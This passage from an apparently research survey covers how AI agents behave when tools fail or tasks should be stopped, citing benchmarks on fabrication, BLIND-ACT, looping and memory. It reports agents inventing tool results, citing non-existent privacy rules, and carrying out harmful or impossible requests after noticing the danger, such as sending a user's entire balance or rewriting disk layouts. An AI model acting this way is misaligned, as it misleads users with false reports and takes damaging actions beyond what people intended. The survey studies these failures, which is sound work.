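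The most effective remedy was a short addition to the prompt that required the model to write a line giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED before answering. The instruction listed errors, empty results, redacted placeholders, unreadable text and data of the wrong shape as failures. Dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Of the 688 items, 92 improved and one got worse.

Sethi and colleagues compared this with two instructions that told the model to check the reply but named no alternative to answering. With one, 6.54% of responses were dishonest, and with the other, 4.51%. The researchers conclude that the key is to name a failure state, meaning a permitted response other than an answer. They may be right, but their instruction that names one also lists most of the defects in the benchmark, so it could work partly by telling the model what to look for.

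The same addition helped in the framework prompts, but less. With CrewAI's prompt, the dishonest rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09% on subject areas that the researchers had held back while choosing the remedy. The rate fell to 3.56% with LlamaIndex's prompt and to 5.81% with smolagents'. When a model wrote FAILED, the text below was honest more than 99% of the time, but nearly half of the responses without a status line contained fabrications.

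Every reply in this benchmark is unusable, so a model that wrote FAILED every time would get a perfect score. The results therefore can't show how often the instruction would lead a model to reject good data.

### Why rates differ so much between studies

Published fabrication rates range from below 1% to above 50%, and much of the spread comes from what each study counts. The high figure comes from *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, in which Singh (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models tool replies that were empty, garbled or incomplete but marked as successes. The answer counted as fabricated in 56.6% of 396 valid runs.

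Like Sethi and colleagues, Singh finds that unsignalled failures are dangerous, but the two sets of percentages are not comparable. Singh counts "no transactions found" as a fabrication when the tool returned an empty list. In ordinary software, an empty list with a success code usually means that nothing was found, so the agent's reading is often reasonable. Small differences in wording can also change how a reply is classified. A reply that no profile data was available counted as fabricated, while a reply that the agent had been unable to retrieve the profile, and that the data might not be available, counted as honest.

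The wording of the prompt also affected which false explanation a user received. When Singh added a standard request to protect privacy and data security, refusals that cited a non-existent restriction rose from one in 396 runs to 15 in 380. Nine of the 15 concerned medical records. In these cases, the user would blame a privacy rule for a tool failure.

Singh left out 66 runs that hit a limit on the number of steps. The Llama models tended to repeat their calls over and over after an unfamiliar error code. Such runs are failures of another kind, but a study that measures only final answers misses them.

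*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) reports fabrication rates at the low end of the range, with models adding invented data in only 0.13 to 2.42% of tasks. It tested 19 models on 750 tasks that needed a tool. The tools worked and returned usable values that differed from what a model would probably remember, so that Soni could tell whether the model had used them. For 18 of the 19 models, the most common failure was not calling the tool at all, which happened in 12 to 29% of tasks.

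This fits the view that models mostly invent results when a tool doesn't return the information they need, but Soni's tasks can't test that view because their tools always return it. The low rate also excludes results that a model made up without calling the tool, because Soni counts those cases as skipped calls. Two models outside the main ranking made no valid calls, but several of their answers attributed plausible values to a tool.

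### Missing values and missing rows

Truncation was the most dangerous fault in Kaynar and colleagues' study (38.3%) and almost harmless in Sethi and colleagues' (3.5%). The two studies truncated replies differently. In the September study, the reply broke off before the requested value, so a model looking for an account balance found none. In the November study, the reply contained half of the rows, which the agent could still add up. An agent can see that a value it looks for is missing, but the reply may give no sign that rows are missing.

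The most harmful faults in both studies put something where the agent expected an answer, such as a redacted or corrupted value, or half a table that could still be totalled. Real services produce such results too. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) describes a service that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then presents as "the records". Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent plausible but slightly wrong requests to 15 public research services. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count as a success. ChEMBL, a chemistry database, returned a count of 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225.

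The same distinction explains why instructions to be honest work in some tests and not in others. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report unavailable data and never to give a value that no tool had returned. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but it improved most on visible errors and didn't improve on partial data. An agent that totals half a table can follow this instruction literally, since its figure comes from a tool.

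Dip and colleagues tested the point more directly with seven open models. Each task asked how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. The faulty service returned a plausible wrong number, for example by ignoring one condition. The agent saw only that number, so it could not detect the fault however carefully it read the reply. In some runs, the scaffold made extra queries, detected that the numbers were inconsistent, and warned the agent. The researchers also varied whether the prompt allowed the answer "cannot be determined".

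The table compares these instructions. The studies measure different kinds of error, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Fault | Added instruction | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, or a reply with no usable value (Sethi and colleagues) | Write OK or FAILED first | 14.10% dishonest | 0.87% |
| Permission denied (Kaynar and colleagues) | Report missing data, invent nothing | 15% fabricated | 6% |
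| Partial data (Kaynar and colleagues) | Report missing data, invent nothing | 38% fabricated | 40% |
| Wrong count, no warning (Dip and colleagues) | May answer "cannot be determined" | 74.0% wrong | 73.3% |
| Wrong count, with a warning (Dip and colleagues) | May answer "cannot be determined" | 70.1% wrong | 18.2% |

Permission to abstain did not help agents that had no sign of trouble, and a warning alone helped very little. Combining the two removed most of the wrong answers. Some of those wrong answers were not strictly fabrications, since an agent that repeats a tool's number without any warning has some support for it. Stating the number as fact is much harder to defend after a warning from the scaffold that it failed a check.

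Zhu and colleagues got better results from a general warning. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 6.75% of tasks that had a hidden one-time fault. When the prompt warned that tools might fail and suggested what to do, it completed 43.25%. The warning helped because the faults produced values that an agent could recognize as wrong if it checked for errors, such as a negative stock count.

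### Seeing the evidence and acting on it

A wrong answer after a hidden tool fault doesn't show whether the agent overlooked evidence of the fault or never had any. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) recorded when evidence against a false tool result reached the agent and when the agent first relied on that result. It tested two DeepSeek models, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 on simulated airline and retail tasks.

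In one test, an airline tool gave a return flight a date too early to fit with the outbound flight. The outbound date was in the same reply, so the agents could have spotted the conflict, but they used the false date in all 149 runs that the researchers analysed.

In another test, a tool confirmed a change to a booking without making it. In all 29 of its runs, GPT-5.6 Luna reread the booking before relying on the confirmation, and it accepted the false confirmation only once. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never reread the booking and accepted the confirmation in all 30 runs. Across the five models, agents accepted it in 101 of 141 runs. Evidence that the booking hadn't changed was already visible in 17 of these, arrived too late in 27 and never appeared in 57, so most of these failures came from not checking the booking.

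The timing also affected how the runs ended. Of the 27 agents that saw the evidence late, 26 no longer supported the false claim by the end. Of the 17 that had seen it in time but used the false result anyway, 14 still supported the claim. Whether agents looked at the evidence depended partly on the scaffold. When He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted agents to reread the booking, agents accepted the false result in all 115 of a set of paired runs, up from 76.

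When agents receive a clear warning, the remaining problem is what they report. The open models tested by Dip and colleagues stated an average confidence of 0.43 after a warning, compared with 1.00 in runs without a fault, and 40% of their wrong answers after a warning mentioned it. These agents had registered the problem but still gave the number, although some also reported their doubt.

Results varied widely even among three models from the same company and generation. GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong counts in 89.4% of runs with no warning, 11.3% with a warning, and 2.3% with a warning and permission to abstain. GPT-5.6 Luna's rates under the same conditions were 59.0%, 63.2% and 45.1%. Sol was the worst of the three at questioning a plausible number but the best at acting on a warning, so an agent's skill at one is a poor predictor of its skill at the other.

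The warning system and permission to abstain also lowered the three GPT-5.6 models' accuracy on fault-free tasks from 92.1% to 78.7%. When Dip and colleagues told the models to run the consistency check themselves, wrong answers under faults fell to 4.5%, but correct answers on fault-free tasks fell to 20.4%. Dip and colleagues suspect that the models refused to answer most of the time. If so, the models failed to tell good data from bad, and permission to abstain cannot fix that.

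Fault injection can therefore separate noticing a fault from reporting it, by making the fault more visible or by giving the agent another permitted answer. It doesn't explain why a model that has noticed a gap still fills it. Training may have rewarded definite answers, as Kalai and colleagues argue, but the task can also require one. Dip and colleagues asked for replies in the form "count=<n>", which has no obvious place for "unknown", and CrewAI's prompt pushes the agent to give a final answer. Permission to abstain would help in either case, because it counters both a trained habit and a demand in the prompt.

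## Tests in which the right move is to stop

When a tool fails, an agent can often finish its task another way. But it should stop when the request is impossible, harmful or missing something essential. Researchers have built tests from such tasks to see whether agents stop. They have also measured how often agents repeat an action that has just failed, and whether models stick with a losing plan because of what they have already put into it.

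### Requests an agent should not carry out

*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, October 2025) tested agents that operate a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard. Its benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 tasks on a virtual machine with ordinary programs such as a browser, an email client and an office suite. At each step, most of the agents received a screenshot and a text description of the screen. An agent could stop by returning DONE or FAIL, and the scaffold cut it off after 15 steps.

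In 30 of the tasks, the instruction is harmless but the agent finds something harmful while carrying it out. One user asks the agent to copy a text file into a comment on John Doe's post, and the file contains a death threat. Another 30 tasks leave out information the agent needs. For example, a user asks the agent to run the script that tidies up a folder, but the folder contains two scripts. Agents often chose one by its name without opening it, and it deleted all the files. The last 30 tasks are contradictory or impossible, such as protecting confidential files by giving everyone full access to them, or creating a 20,000 GB partition on a 54 GB disk.

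In the tasks with missing details, some agents also made up email addresses or amounts of money. When an instruction to transfer money didn't specify the amount or the account, GPT-4.1 chose both and sent the entire $2,350 in the checking account.

An automated judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, read each run along with a note on what could go wrong in that task. It recorded whether the agent set out to do the undesired thing, which Shayegani and colleagues call "blind goal-directedness", and whether the agent completed it. The last column of the table gives results with an added prompt telling the agent to consider safety and feasibility, and to pause and reflect before each step.

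| Model | Set out to do it | Completed it | Set out to do it, with the added prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 57.7% | 82.1% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.8% | 17.7% | 77.7% |
| o4-mini | 86.6% | 57.7% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% | 61.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4% | 54.1% | 44.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4% | 21.1% | 88.8% |
| Computer-Use-Preview | 73.3% | 43.3% | 63.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.5% | 35.5% | 45.6% |
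| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% | 21.1% |
| Average | 80.8% | 41.3% | 61.4% |

The researchers tried candidate tasks on several agents and kept only those that reliably produced the behaviour, so the average of 80.8% doesn't measure how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. The differences between models are more informative, since all nine faced the same tasks.

The judge may also have been too strict on the contradictory and impossible tasks. It agreed with human reviewers on 93.75% of 48 sampled GPT-4.1 runs. But of the 16 sampled runs with contradictory or impossible goals, the judge flagged ten and the reviewers only seven. The average rate for these tasks, 87.4%, is therefore probably too high.

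### Agents that look safe because they are weak

The two smallest models, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-7B, set out to do the wrong thing about as often as GPT-5. Llama completed only about a fifth of what it had set out to do and Qwen about a quarter, while the other seven completed more than half. Anyone who checked only the final state of the desktop would have ranked these two as the safest of the nine. Shayegani and colleagues conclude that they look safer only because they are less able to carry out the task.

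A similar effect appeared within single models in an exercise by AI institutes and government offices from nine participants, including Singapore, Canada and the UK. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two unnamed models on tasks involving fraud and leaks of private information, which the institutes translated from English into eight other languages. The Canadian team found many cases in which an agent went along with a harmful request in both English and Farsi, but completed it in English and got only partway in Farsi.

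The team attributes this to the agents' trouble using tools in Farsi, and expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as their tool use improves. The comparison used the same weights in both languages, so it avoids the usual problem of comparing models that differ in training as well as ability. It isn't a perfect test of ability, though, because translation errors broke some of the tools.

Harm is also prevented by accident when a task is impossible. Agents completed only 28.9% of the contradictory and impossible tasks, largely because nearly half of them cannot be done. Attempting an impossible task can still cause damage. When the graphical disk tool would not create the 20,000 GB partition, some agents switched to terminal commands that rewrite the disk's layout, and in some runs the virtual machine could no longer start. These agents had already seen the action fail, so their persistence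 was clearly unjustified.

### Noticing the problem and going ahead

The added prompt cut Claude Opus 4's rate of setting out to do the wrong thing from 63.3% to 21.1%, without any change to the model's weights. GPT-4.1's rate fell by almost half. The models could evidently respond to many of the problems but didn't do so by default, which is hard to explain by a lack of ability.

Qwen2.5-7B got slightly worse with the same prompt, as one would expect if it didn't recognise the problems. DeepSeek-R1 improved only a little, but it can't process images and worked from the text description of the screen, so it may have lacked some of the evidence.

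Some of the improvement may be mere timidity. As in Sethi and colleagues' benchmark, an agent that always declined would get a perfect score.

Some transcripts show that the agent noticed the problem and continued anyway. When prompted to consider safety, o4-mini wrote that giving everyone access to the files was insecure and recommended a safer setting, but then typed the insecure one. Claude Sonnet 4 described the 20,000 GB partition as unsafe and unrealistic, then entered the number because the user had asked for it. Shayegani and colleagues present these as illustrations and don't count how often such cases occurred.

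The training explanation fits such cases well, since developers train models to do what users ask. But the scaffold may also have contributed. Before giving the command, o4-mini wrote that this was the next step "if you still want to proceed". That reads like a question to the user, but the agent included the command in the same reply and the scaffold ran it. If the agent had had a tool for asking the user, it might have waited for an answer.

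### Measuring repetition

An agent working on a hopeless task may keep repeating the same failed action. *TIDE*, a February 2026 study of 17 models, measures this with a "loop ratio". The study defines a cycle as a series of actions that returns the environment to its starting state, with no shorter cycle inside it. A single action that changes nothing also counts as a cycle. If the agent immediately repeats a cycle with exactly the same actions, the repeat is a loop.

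loop ratio = actions in repeated cycles / all actions

The first pass through a cycle doesn't count toward the loop ratio, because an agent can learn something by going down a dead end and coming back. If an agent is denied permission to save a file, repeats the same command nine times, and takes 12 actions in total, its loop ratio is 9/12, or 75%.

The measure counts every identical repeat as a loop, even a sensible second attempt to open a locked database. This matters little in the study's five main environments, where the paper assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. The environments are BlocksWorld (rearranging stacks of blocks), FrozenLake (crossing a grid without falling into holes), Sudoku, AlfWorld (household chores described in text) and WebShop (finding products in a simulated shop).

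The table compares smaller and larger models from the same developer. Each cell gives the smaller model's loop ratio, then the larger one's, in per cent.

| Models (billions of parameters) | BlocksWorld | FrozenLake | Sudoku | AlfWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Instruct (4, 30) | 15.8 → 1.0 | 32.0 → 37.7 | 22.5 → 4.2 | 0.3 → 0.5 | 36.7 → 5.7 |
| Qwen3 Thinking (4, 30) | 28.5 → 2.0 | 9.8 → 5.3 | 34.3 → 2.2 | 4.4 → 1.3 | 4.5 → 0.7 |
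| Llama 3 (8, 70) | 3.2 → 0.0 | 5.4 → 9.5 | 14.7 → 2.7 | 0.9 → 0.0 | 2.1 → 1.6 |
| GLM-4 (9, 32) | 7.6 → 1.2 | 16.7 → 5.1 | 9.5 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 0.0 | 1.5 → 0.1 |
| Mistral (7, 14) | 51.0 → 6.0 | 63.3 → 4.3 | 15.7 → 6.9 | 10.4 → 2.7 | 17.5 → 4.0 |

The larger model looped less in 22 of the 25 comparisons, and two of the three exceptions were on FrozenLake. *TIDE* describes the fall in looping as consistent, which is a little too strong. Some of the pairs also differ in training as well as size, because they come from different releases. Still, the strongest models, DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had loop rates of at most 0.2% in all five environments.

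Training to reason at length had mixed effects. Phi-4-reasoning, a version of Phi-4 with this training, looped far less than Phi-4 on FrozenLake (1.4% against 24.3%) and Sudoku (1.0% against 21.0%), but far more on WebShop (35.7% against 2.6%). The large reasoning model gpt-oss-120b also had loop ratios above 9% on AlfWorld and WebShop, though it hardly looped on the puzzles. Perhaps reasoning training helps less when a model has to act to find things out, as in a shop or a house, than when it can work out the answer by thinking, as in a puzzle.

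An agent can have a low loop ratio and still fail most tasks. Llama-3.1-8B had a loop ratio of 5.4% on FrozenLake but solved only 12% of the tasks, so it mostly failed in other ways.

### A better model that repeats itself more

One comparison in the joint testing exercise goes against the trend. In tests led by the UK's AI Security Institute, two openly released models, Model E and Model F, attempted hacking puzzles that required finding a hidden text string. The agents had ten attempts at each of 79 tasks from the Intercode benchmark and 40 harder ones from Cybench. They could also call a tool named "give_up".

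| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Intercode attempts solved | about two thirds | just over half |
| Cybench attempts solved | about 10% | about 8% |
| Made the same call at least three times in a row | 28.9% | 12.4% |
| Repeated nearly the same reasoning in consecutive steps | 55.3% | 3.6% |
| Failed attempts that ended in giving up | under 10% | about 40% |
| Failed Cybench attempts that reached the token limit | about 81% | 19% |

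Model E solved more puzzles but repeated itself much more and rarely gave up. Its extra effort in failed runs was mostly wasted. When Seah and colleagues raised its limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), its success rate barely changed. A more capable model can therefore be less likely to stop, at least when compared with a model trained differently.

Model F may well have given up on puzzles that it could have solved, since it solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. Its giving up more often is therefore not evidence of better judgement. An automated scan, which makes mistakes, also found unfounded or misleading statements in more of Model F's attempts (about 76%, against 66% for Model E), so it gives no reason to think that a model that gives up more is more honest. Persistence does not in itself lead to dishonesty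 either, since the agents that retried most in Kaynar and colleagues' tests admitted failure most often.

Giving up was at least reasonable in some cases. One puzzle required an internet file that the test machine couldn't reach, and both models failed it on all ten attempts. Signs of such faults appeared in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The researchers think these tasks could still be solved in other ways, but a weaker agent may not have found one.

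One of Model E's loops began after the model had tried to stop. In two consecutive turns it wrote that it was giving up because the system didn't respond to its tool calls, and each time it wrote out a call to the give_up tool, but the run continued. The call appears in the transcript as part of the model's text, so the scaffold probably never processed it as a tool call. Seah and colleagues list the case as an example of stagnant reasoning, but if the scaffold missed the call, the fault lies at least partly in the interface between the model and the scaffold.

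### Why agents repeat themselves

*TIDE* links loops to overconfidence. It measures how widely a model spreads probability across the possible next actions at each step. The probabilities were much more concentrated during loops than at other times, so the model gave nearly all the probability to an action that had just failed. But the loop itself could be partly causing this, because language models tend to continue patterns in their text. A prompt that contains the same command five times makes a sixth more likely.

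An experiment with a mechanical puzzle fits this second account. Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, simulated a "lockbox" with four moving parts that can block one another. The agent has to move the parts to work out how they block each other. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, opened the box in 23.3% of trials when it received an exact description of the parts after each move. When the researchers falsified the reported outcomes of 40% of moves, chosen at random, the success rate was about 2.85 times as high, or roughly two thirds of trials. It fell again when they falsified more.

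Repetition changed in the opposite direction. Zenkri and Brock counted a series of three or more moves as a repeat if it occurred at least twice in a trial. Repeats were about 26% less likely at the best noise level than with correct reports, and success was lower where they were more common (a correlation of −0.69). GPT-4o did worst when its information was perfect, so missing information can't explain these loops. The false reports may have helped by making each pass look different from the last. With 30 trials at each noise level, the exact figures are uncertain, and the researchers present the link between repetition and success as a plausible mechanism.

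Raising a model's temperature, a setting that makes its choices more varied, is a poor general remedy for repetition. When testers in the joint exercise raised it from 0.55 to 1.15 for Model E, the number of distinct tool calls on Intercode rose by about 142%, but average scores fell by about 39%. The lockbox has so few possible moves that an agent can find the solution by chance once it stops repeating itself. A hacking puzzle has far too many moves for that, so the agent also has to think of a better approach.

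On real desktops, some loops have a simpler cause, which is that the agent clicks in the wrong place. *TIDE* also analysed existing records of agents on OSWorld, the desktop environment that BLIND-ACT builds on. For four of the five agents, clicks made up between 47% and 57% of the actions in loops, and the paper concludes that the agents often had trouble locating things on the screen. An agent that misses a button by a few pixels and tries the same spot again has the right plan but is clicking the wrong spot. This kind of repetition should become rarer as models get better at reading screens.

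### Loops written into the software

A scaffold can also keep a run going with little help from the model. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) calls this an "infinite agentic loop", in which the output of a model or tool triggers another costly call, whose output can trigger the next, with no effective limit on the whole path.

One of their examples comes from a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. Its code calls a model and, if the reply contains neither text nor a tool call, adds the message "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and calls the model again. The code doesn't limit the number of attempts, so if the model keeps returning blank replies, the loop continues and the prompt gets longer each time. The scaffold makes each new call, so the repetition doesn't come from a decision by the model.

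In another project, LiteRAG, the code prompts a model for a plan and tries to parse it. If parsing fails, the code discards the error and prompts the model again, with no limit on retries. If the model always got the format slightly wrong, the loop would never end.

Hou and colleagues searched for such loops in 6,549 public software projects, with 33 million lines of Python code between them. A simple search for loops would have been useless, since every agent has one and many are hidden inside frameworks. Their program, IAL-Scan, therefore works in stages:

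1. It translates each project into a common description of its model calls, tool calls, stored messages, exits and limits. This includes steps that a framework carries out behind the scenes, such as handing a task from one agent to another.
2. It connects these into a graph and looks for groups of steps that can lead back to themselves.
3. It keeps a group only if a run can reach it and if each pass makes a costly call or adds to the stored text.
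4. It checks whether a limit covers the whole path. A cap on one agent's turns is no help if an outer loop can restart that agent forever.

An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit, because the model may never produce that output. The program found 340 candidates in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 then filtered out likely false alarms, which left 74. Two of the researchers inspected these independently and confirmed 68, in 47 projects. The other six had limits that were hard to find, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

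Only about 0.7% of the projects had a confirmed loop. The true share is higher, because the researchers found seven more cases when they checked alerts from two other methods. They confirmed the loops by inspecting code, so the count covers places where an agent could run without end but doesn't measure how often that happens.

Whether the loop ends when it should depends partly on the model. In 26 of the 68 cases, the model's own output determines when the loop ends, and a better model would probably end it sooner. In 28 cases, some of them also among the 26, the code retries according to what a tool returns. If that tool is permanently broken, the code may keep calling even an excellent model. All 68 cases lack an effective limit. Popular frameworks offer limits, such as a maximum number of turns, but developers can leave them out, switch them off or attach them to the wrong part of the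 program.

### Sticking with a losing investment

People often put more money into a failing project because they have already spent so much on it. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, and economists call it the sunk-cost fallacy. A language model might have learned the same tendency from human writing, which would be another reason agents persist.

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) adapts a classic experiment to test OpenAI's o4-mini. In the experiment, a manager invests $10 million in one of two company divisions, learns how it has done, then divides another $20 million between the two. People are most likely to favour a failing division if they chose it themselves.

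o4-mini did the reverse and allocated money according to performance. After bad results, it gave slightly less to a division it had originally chosen itself (an average of $4.65 million of the $20 million) than to one a predecessor had chosen ($5.18 million). After good results, the originally funded division got about $14 million in either case.

How often the model escalated depended on the setting. In 500 trials, two copies of the model discussed the second investment after bad results. The discussions ended in escalation 46.2% of the time when one copy made the decision and the other only advised, and 99.2% of the time when the two decided as equals.

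In another 2,000 trials, the prompt described a finance executive who had championed a declining division for more than twenty years. The executive was going through a divorce, had a child's college fees to pay, and owned stock options tied to the division. Playing this executive, the model gave the division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget.

Bose reported no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (September 2026). Past spending makes people about 35 percentage points more likely to continue a project, and Bose tested whether it also made the model more likely to continue. The tests used textbook scenarios and, in case the model had memorised those, newly invented ones. Some prompts named the effect, and others presented an ordinary business decision. Bose also cites an earlier study by Pagliaro, which found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects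 in eight models.

The two studies are more consistent than their headline results suggest. In both, a model acting alone with no personal stake showed no escalation. The high figures come only from the pairs and the executive role, neither of which Bose tested.

The result from the executive role is weak evidence of a sunk-cost bias. The stock options gave the character a financial reason to support the division regardless of past spending. The study also had no comparison group, such as the same executive without the options or the long history. The model may just have been playing its part. Bose's results on conformity show how strongly a prompt can encourage such role-playing. Under ordinary instructions, gpt-oss-120B never went along with a group that unanimously gave a wrong answer about the length of some lines. When the prompt named the famous conformity experiment, the model went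 along with the group in 83.3% of trials.

The result for pairs could matter more, because many companies now run agents in teams, but it needs to be replicated because the published figures are inconsistent. Barkett and colleagues report that the average share of money for one division was 0.462 in one group and 0.992 in the other, but give an overall average of 0.487. The groups were almost equal in size, so the overall average should be about 0.73. The pairs' escalation rates also can't be compared directly with the dollar amounts from the model on its own.

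Neither study tested an agent that used tools and ran into failures of its own. Sunk costs also seem an unlikely explanation for most of the loops described above, because an agent that repeats a denied command right after its first attempt has invested almost nothing in it.

### What more capable models would change

Exact repetition is the form of persistence most likely to fade as models improve. The strongest models in *TIDE*, which date from 2025, almost never looped in its test environments. Model E is a reason for some caution, because training a model to solve more problems doesn't necessarily teach it when to stop.

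When an agent should refuse or question a request, greater ability can lead to more harm. Suppose a weak agent attempts the wrong action in 85% of risky tasks and completes a fifth of those attempts, so it does harm in 17% of tasks. A stronger agent that attempts the wrong action as often but completes three fifths of its attempts would do harm in 51%. To do no more harm than the weak agent, it could attempt the wrong action in only about 28% of tasks. Claude Opus 4 was below that rate on BLIND-ACT, but only with an added prompt. Better models may also notice more of the traps, but in some transcripts agents wrote down the danger and then went ahead, so noticing is probably not enough.

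Unbounded loops in software need a different remedy. A limit on turns or retries that covers the whole path would end all 68 of the loops that Hou and colleagues confirmed, whichever model was running. Such a limit is easy to add, but it does little to stop agents from carrying out harmful requests. The agents in BLIND-ACT were limited to 15 steps but still completed the undesired action in 41.3% of tasks.

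## Changing the scaffold while keeping the model

An unbounded retry loop is a fault with any model, but other scaffold features cause trouble only with some models. Researchers study these features by keeping a model's weights fixed and changing the parser, the memory, the instructions or the number of agents on a task.

### A parser that ends the run too early

The clearest example is the parser in Gurram's study, which looks for a final answer before it looks for a tool request. The models used simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools through a scaffold that exchanged plain text. Asked about the weather in a city, a model might write "Action:" and a request for the weather tool, then continue straight to "Final Answer:" and a plausible temperature. The scaffold had no stop sequence, a piece of text at which generation ends, to cut the output off after the request. Because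 the parser looked for a final answer first, the user got the temperature the model had made up.

Gurram could confirm this sequence only for the nine proprietary models, because the step-by-step logs for the four open models no longer exist. No tool ran in 469 of the proprietary models' runs, and in 462 of those the model wrote an action and a final answer together. Some of these answers were only placeholders or statements of what the model was about to do. A judge model found an invented result in 272 of the 469 runs.

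| Model | Runs with no tool call | Share of those with an invented result (judge) | Fabrication rate over all runs (fixed rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95% | 69% | 38.5% |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 77% | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 24% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 39% | 67% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15% | 93% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14% | 86% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | n/a | 0% |

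The fixed rule rarely flags an honest answer but misses about a third of the cases the judge flags, so the rates in the last column are lower bounds. The simulated tools don't seem to explain the fabrication, since four OpenAI models still fabricated in 11.6% of runs with real tools, compared with 13.8% with simulated ones.

Gurram calls the fabrication "a joint product of model and harness". GPT-4o always called a tool and never fabricated under the same parser, so the parser alone can't cause the failure. The model's habit of continuing to write would do much less harm if the scaffold ran the tool before the model continued. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this parser and in 93.5% through its native interface, which delivers tool calls as structured objects. This comparison doesn't measure fabrication, but a model that calls a tool at least has a result to report.

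The table also shows that ending a run without a tool call and inventing a result are separate tendencies. GPT-4.1-mini seldom ended a run without a tool call, but when it did, it nearly always invented a result. GPT-4o-mini ended runs this way four times as often, but invented a result in only a quarter of them. A better parser would address the first tendency, but the second could still appear in other situations.

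Gurram recommends a native interface, a stop sequence, or a parser that rejects any final answer that comes after an action that hasn't run. A teaching notebook from Hugging Face, pcuenq's *Upload dummy_agent_library.ipynb*, demonstrates the stop sequence with Llama-3.2-3B. When asked about the weather in London, the model wrote a tool request and then its own "observation", with a high of 12°C and a 60% chance of rain. When the code stopped generation at the word "Observation:", the model wrote only the request.

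Even this fix has to suit the model. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025), which describes a tool for analysing faulty computer chips, reports that Mixtral stopped correctly at "Observation" but Llama 3 models ran past it, probably because they split the text into different pieces. The tool's developers added a version that used "Response" and switched between the two according to the model.

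A native interface can also reduce persistence. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), switching Llama-3.1-8B from a plain-text loop to a native interface cut the share of runs that used up their allowance of tool calls from 61% to 8% on table tasks and from 71% to 20% in mathematics. The switch doesn't always increase tool use, though. On graph tasks, the call share fell from 0.75 to 0.25.

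### Memory that preserves a mistake

An error in an agent's memory can carry over from one run to the next, unlike a parser fault, which affects only one run. Reflexion, a 2023 method, is meant to let an agent learn from failure without changing its weights. The agent attempts a task and finds out only that it failed. The model then writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and the scaffold adds it to the prompt for the next attempt.

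Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, analysed existing logs of GPT-3.5-turbo, a model several years old, using this method on 134 simulated household tasks. To find memories that had stopped changing, they measured how often reflections repeated earlier ones:

repetition rate = reflections that nearly copy an earlier one / (all reflections − 1)

The subtraction leaves out the first reflection, which has nothing to copy. An agent that wrote nine reflections, six of them near copies, would have a rate of 6/8, or 75%. Dixit and colleagues call a memory "frozen" when the rate is at least 50%. Of the 50 tasks that needed reflection, 16 had frozen memories, and none of the 121 reflections on those tasks named the right object. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the scaffold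 had given it the correct task at the start of every attempt.

Tasks with frozen memories took an average of 7.6 attempts, compared with 1.5 for other tasks. Part of this difference comes from the metric, because an agent that succeeds after one reflection has had no chance to repeat itself.

False memories can last because they affect what the agent tries next. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, gives the example of an agent that wrongly concludes that a certain call always fails. The agent never makes the call again, so it never gets the evidence that would correct its mistake. The agent with the mug kept trying, but it couldn't learn from a bare report of failure that it had the wrong task. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites other studies with similar results, including one in which agents gave their own wrong runs high scores and later reused them.

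To test whether memory caused the failures, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks and wiped the agent's memory before each attempt. The agent solved two tasks on the first attempt, having previously needed seven and eight attempts. It failed the other 14 after ten attempts each, which the researchers attributed to a lack of ability.

Their figures conflict. According to the text, the agent with its memory solved none of the 16 tasks within ten attempts, but a table lists 12 as solved by then in the original logs. If the table is right, the agent solved ten of the 14 "too hard" tasks despite its false memories, or even with some help from them. The harm is therefore clearest in the two tasks it solved at once without memory.

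The researchers stopped relying on the model's own diagnosis and had a program search the log for repeated actions and actions that had no effect, then list them in the prompt for the next reflection. The share of reflections naming the right object rose from zero to 86%, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. Much of that rise in correct naming was to be expected, because the new prompt restated the task and told the model to name exact objects. The agent still solved only three of the 16 tasks.

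Changing the model instead of the prompt removed the same false belief. GPT-4o-mini named the right object in all 142 of its reflections in the original reflection loop, but it solved only two tasks. In one unsolved task, it made nine attempts in a row in which it copied its numbered plans into the action field, where they had no effect.

### Instructions that leave no honest reply

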